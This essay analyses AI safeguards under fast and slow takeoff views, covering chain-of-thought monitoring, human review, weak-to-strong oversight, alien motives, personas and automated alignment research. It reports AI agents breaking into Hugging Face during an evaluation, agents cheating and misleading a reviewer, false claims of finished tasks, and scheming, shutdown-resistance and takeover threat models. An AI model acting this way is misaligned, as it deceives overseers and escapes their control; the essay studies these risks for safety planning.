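If a company relies on AI progressing slowly through the human range and progress then speeds up, the result could be the severe harms that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent, some of them irreversible. A company that prepares too late may also have to pause its work anyway, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, when it had to stop research work and rebuild its security at what it called "great cost".

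Preparing for a fast passage is worthwhile if p × e × H is greater than K, where p is the probability of a fast passage that causes serious harm if nobody prepares, H is the cost of that harm, e is the share of it that preparation would prevent, and K is the cost of preparing. Suppose the harm would cost $200 billion, near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm, and preparation would cost $5 billion and prevent half the harm (both preparation figures are invented). Preparation would then be worthwhile if p were above 5%. If the harm were ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.5%. Even someone who thinks a slow passage much more likely could therefore find early preparation worth the money.

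The same calculation can count against a particular precaution. A company adds to K each time it halts its work for a false alarm. If a less careful competitor would build the dangerous system anyway, e may be close to zero. This supports rules that bind every developer, but companies have also used competition as a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Zvi, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic slowed down in November anyway, but governments cannot plan around a delay that depends on what a company decides at the time.

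Some precautions are worth taking whether AI passes human level quickly or slowly. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which will help protect it from ordinary hackers even if AI progress slows down. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. A halt to training, however, has little value if the danger never comes. Companies therefore have good reason to start work on security, isolation and better tests at an early warning level, and to wait for stronger evidence before halting training completely.

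Governments need warning levels too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their longer timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August. Leading a task under supervision is not quite the same as automating it. But if the share rises as much in the six months after August as it did in the six months before, it will pass 50% by February 2027. A government that reviewed its plans every August would learn of this six months late.

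## Oversight and alignment under each view

An early warning helps only if developers have safeguards that work on the system that triggered it. Some safeguards provide oversight, with people or programs checking what a system does. Others aim at alignment, so that the system should behave as intended even when nobody checks. Nearly all safeguards depend on machine minds resembling human ones in some way, or on developers having time to use them, and the two views differ on both.

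### Reading the chain of thought

Oversight would be easiest if people could watch a model think. Reasoning models make this partly possible, because a person or another model can read the chain of thought and check it for signs of deception or plans to break the rules.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki calls monitoring the chain of thought the company's primary bet for checking whether a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan when it reasons. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good.

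The method covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a model can complete ten-minute tasks without writing anything down but needs a long chain of thought for ten-hour tasks. It could then form a plan that takes a few minutes of thought without leaving a trace in the text, though a plan that takes hours should leave one.

Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, and he gives three reasons:

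1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary around the text they mean to leave alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

An independent estimate supports the last reason. It puts GPT-6 Astra's ability without written reasoning well ahead of what forecasters expected for 2028.

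All of this could happen with a model that thinks like a human, since people also plan silently and choose their words carefully when they know others will read them. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if a model does its difficult reasoning in language people can read, which is a much weaker condition than thinking like a human. Fast progress threatens monitoring more than alien thinking does, because models are likely to get better at working without written reasoning as they improve. Pachocki hopes to slow the decline by training monitors that can also read a network's internal activity.

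### People as judges

People can also judge a model's work instead of its reasoning. This works well when the work is a program that has to pass a test, but badly when it is an assessment of whether a new model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

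If Pachocki is right about machine intelligence, such tasks will probably become more common. He argues that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence because it comes from a fundamentally different process. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. The resulting system uses abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour, but nobody can fully describe how it works. Training also tends to improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A system can therefore become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, and its capabilities become harder to judge as it surpasses them in more areas.

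Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not check for it.

They also describe a problem that would arise even if a model thought exactly as people do. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, reviewers would catch 80 of them, and training eliminates 90% of those 80. The model now makes 28 errors, but reviewers will miss 20 of them, or 71%, up from 20% before training. The work has improved, but a clean review is now a less reliable sign that it is sound.

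Extra time helps only if people can use it to discover their mistakes safely. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake was harmless, but developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe may find out only after releasing it.

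Correct findings can add up to a wrong conclusion if they are treated as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and then receives ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 to 1,024, or about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the chance is still 33%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of papers that all assume the persona selection model correctly explains how AI behaves. If a field took human-likeness for granted, all of its papers could depend on the same mistaken assumption.

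### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

AI could help people make these judgements. In debate, two models argue over a claim, and a person has to settle only the point on which the dispute depends. Debate is a kind of scalable oversight, which usually means breaking a question people can't judge into smaller ones they can. Bowkis and colleagues point out that experts will still disagree about some of the smaller questions, and that existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. The approach also fails if a model's argument uses concepts people don't have, because no part of the argument would then be simple enough for them to check.

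Another possibility is that a strong model can learn the right lesson from a supervisor who makes mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a weak model on questions with correct answers.
2. The weak model answered new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a stronger model on those answers.
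4. They compared it with a copy of the stronger model that had learned from correct answers.

Anthropic uses a measure called the performance gap recovered, (s − w)/(c − w), where w is the weak model's score, s is the score of the strong model it taught, and c is the best score the strong model could reach. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 84% out of a possible 90%, the strong model has recovered 0.8 of the gap.

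Burns and colleagues found that strong models could outperform the weaker models that taught them. With an added technique, GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes such results to the stronger model's better internal representations. If the strong model already has a concept close to the one being taught, even faulty examples may be enough to pick it out.

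This explanation makes the human-likeness argument relevant to safety. A model pretrained on human text has probably learned what people mean by honesty, so an imperfect human supervisor may be able to draw on that knowledge. But this may be harder than it was in the experiment, where both models had learned from human text and were the same kind of network. A person and a future AI could have much less in common. Developers also could not calculate the performance gap recovered for a system that exceeds every human judge, because they would not know c.

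In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude could find better ways to close the gap by itself. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 started from deliberately vague directions and shared their findings on a forum. The Decoder reported that they beat human researchers, but that the results disappeared in production. A method that works on a small research task may not work when training a commercial model.

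### Strange motives

Good oversight matters most if AI systems want something very different from what people want. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that current training methods will lead to such motives and then to disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, gave the argument in premise form in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). In outline:

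1. AI systems built with anything like current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such a system most wants is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind will be able to take over the world and will then pursue what it wants as hard as it can.
4. Therefore, if people build superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will take over and make the world basically worthless by human standards.

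Carlsmith thinks premise 1 is plausible but far from certain. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. But language models learn what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" early in training, so these concepts can shape their motives. He adds that if we treat a model's bizarre behaviour as evidence of strange motives, we should also count the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations. When he wrote the essay, models that misbehaved were mostly pursuing goals people could understand, such as completing a task. Still, some published chains of thought gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind".

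Carlsmith sees premise 2 as a version of an older claim that an AI's values have to be exactly right. Under that claim, an AI that controlled all the world's resources and valued everything people value except friendship might sacrifice every friendship for a tiny gain in something else. Carlsmith accepts that small errors could be disastrous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes without limit, but he denies that anyone needs to build one. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" by, for example, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

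A system of that kind could be safe with imperfect values. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two values lead to the same behaviour in training but differ in some other cases, and the AI might still be honest in every situation that matters. Similarly, a program that recognises cats can be fooled by images that would not fool a person, but it classifies most new photographs correctly. An AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some possible situation, but this leads to catastrophe only if the AI actually meets such a situation, has a real chance to do great harm there, and responds by seeking power.

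OpenAI's agents provided a partial test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Pachocki, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. Their training carried over imperfectly, with serious but not catastrophic results, which is the distinction Carlsmith draws. However, the incident shows that harm does not require an alien goal, since the agents were trying to do well in an evaluation.

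Carlsmith's comparison with image recognition understates how reliable such a system would have to be. If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue each time it has a dangerous opportunity, and its copies meet a million such opportunities, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on what one rogue copy could do before people and the other copies stopped it. Carlsmith expects most copies to remain available to help, but copies share their faults, so a situation that leads one to go rogue could have the same effect on many others.

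He also acknowledges two problems that his reply does not solve. An AI told to make money without lying may look for another harmful method that nobody thought to forbid. A scheming AI may behave well in tests so that people will trust it later, in which case its good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it will act once it has power.

A fast takeoff would make all this worse. Carlsmith wants developers to test a system thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more freedom, so that they are predicting how a familiar mind will behave in a new situation. He compares this to getting to know an emulated human before trusting it with an important job. Giving it an intelligence-enhancing drug on its first day in the job would undo much of the value of knowing it. In a fast takeoff, a system could gain abilities and opportunities at the same time, and developers might switch to a new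 kind of AI whose behavior they could predict little about from their earlier tests.

### Human characters and their problems

If the danger is that AI will have strange motives, developers might try to give it a familiar, decent human character. This measure depends more than any other on AI being humanlike. Ordinary intuition about people is also most useful here, as long as the character really controls what the system does.

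Pachocki doubts that the character will keep control under enough reinforcement learning. A model's thoughts may seem well intentioned at first, but if developers train it hard to achieve very difficult goals, it can learn to rationalise whatever achieves them, much as people do. He believes this probably happened in at least one of the recent security incidents involving another company's model. Pachocki is not a neutral judge, because he works for a competitor of Anthropic, which developed the persona selection model. But Anthropic has not ruled out the possibility that the character could lose control either.

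Pachocki does not think the main alternative is safe either. Developers can have an AI grade a model's actions against written principles during reinforcement learning and reward the model for following them. He says this can work very well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on the model generalizing to situations the training did not cover.

A persona that survived would bring its own problems. Carlsmith notes that a person would find an AI's situation very disturbing, and a human-like character might react as a person would. Developers want to be able to shut a model down, change its values and watch everything it does. People generally resist being killed or brainwashed, and many would resent constant surveillance. Some of these measures would be unethical to use on humans. Developers therefore want a character with human decency but without the human desire for self-preservation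 and independence, and few characters in human writing are like that.

Giving an AI unlimited power would be unsafe even if it had human values. Few people would want to make even a kind and honest acquaintance dictator of the world. Carlsmith points out that the standard argument for expecting an AI to seize power applies about equally to one with perfect long-term values, since it could use the power to do good. A human-like AI is easier to predict, but developers still need to limit what it can do.

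### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI progress speeds up because AI does the research, people may be able to keep up only by having AI do safety research too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how well this works on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong).

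For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. After another model approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It then posted the score to a shared forum and started again.

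A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). A method that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of several such scores, so if a method brought no improvement on one test, its overall score was zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

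The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents found something better for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

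Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

The agents still relied on human research, though. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier research lowered their score from 29.4% to 20.7%. On that problem, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach, which builds on one earlier human paper. Familiar methods are easier for people to check, but if this approach has a hidden flaw, nearly every proposal will share it. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem of related errors.

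In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the stronger model's score in a simulated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models were just two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. The result is encouraging if capabilities grow in a series of small steps, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could help align a much stronger one.

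A monitor caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and a few agents tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor relied partly on the agents' chains of thought, so this safeguard will also weaken if those become less informative.

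The most dangerous alignment problems may be the ones nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research, where Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to fail. The latter note that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. People can catch such a claim by running the program, but they have no comparable way to check an agent's sincere but wrong conclusion that its successor is safe.

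Such errors could accumulate if each generation of AI helps to certify the next. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and the assessments are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. That chance is the same however fast takeoff is, but in a fast takeoff all ten assessments could happen within a year, leaving people little chance to find any mistakes.

Testing also takes time. The agents could try about 150 methods because each training run lasted half an hour. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked for days. If each test took a week and five agents worked in parallel, 150 tests would take 30 weeks. In that time, an ability that doubles every four months would grow more than threefold, so the system that needed fixing might already be out of date.

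### Measures for either view

| Measure | What it needs from the system | What fast progress does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Difficult reasoning in a language people can read | Models can do more without writing it down |
| People judging its work | Mistakes that people can notice | Reviewers have too much to check |
| Weaker AI helping to judge stronger AI | Concepts that it shares with its judges | The gap between judge and system may grow |
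| Shaping a persona | A human character that controls its behaviour | Heavy training may distort the character before anyone notices |
| Handing alignment research to AI | Reliable work where people cannot check the answer | Slow tests fall behind new abilities |
| Restricting its access and permissions | Nothing human-like | A more capable system may find a way out |

Restricting access is worthwhile on either view because it is the only measure in the table that does not require a human-like mind or human-like work. However, a restriction that contains one model may fail to contain the next. Developers can strengthen it by following Carlsmith's advice to increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it before giving it more freedom. This causes some delay if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, it may be the only chance to study each new system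 before it can do serious harm.

Developers should also avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought for as long as they can, and build monitors that read a network's internal activity. Monitoring the written reasoning is useful now, whatever produces that reasoning, and monitors of internal activity will be needed most if models stop writing down what matters. Developers need to test both kinds of monitor on known cases of bad behaviour, because a monitor that finds nothing may have missed bad behaviour that was there.

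Experiments on how training carries over to new situations, and on whether a persona survives heavy reinforcement learning, are also useful to both sides. Evidence that a decent persona survives would support the human-likeness view and give developers a tool. If the persona does not survive, developers will have found this out on a system that was not yet dangerous. Automated researchers could already do much of this work, as long as people choose what to measure and hide some of the tests from them.

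The two sides will find it harder to agree on how fast to proceed. Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he wants binding safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. A standard could require developers to show that oversight still works on the current system before each increase in scale. Someone who expects AI to remain human-like and improve slowly should expect developers to meet that standard without much delay, while someone who expects AI to become less human-like and improve quickly would want it in force before the next large training run.
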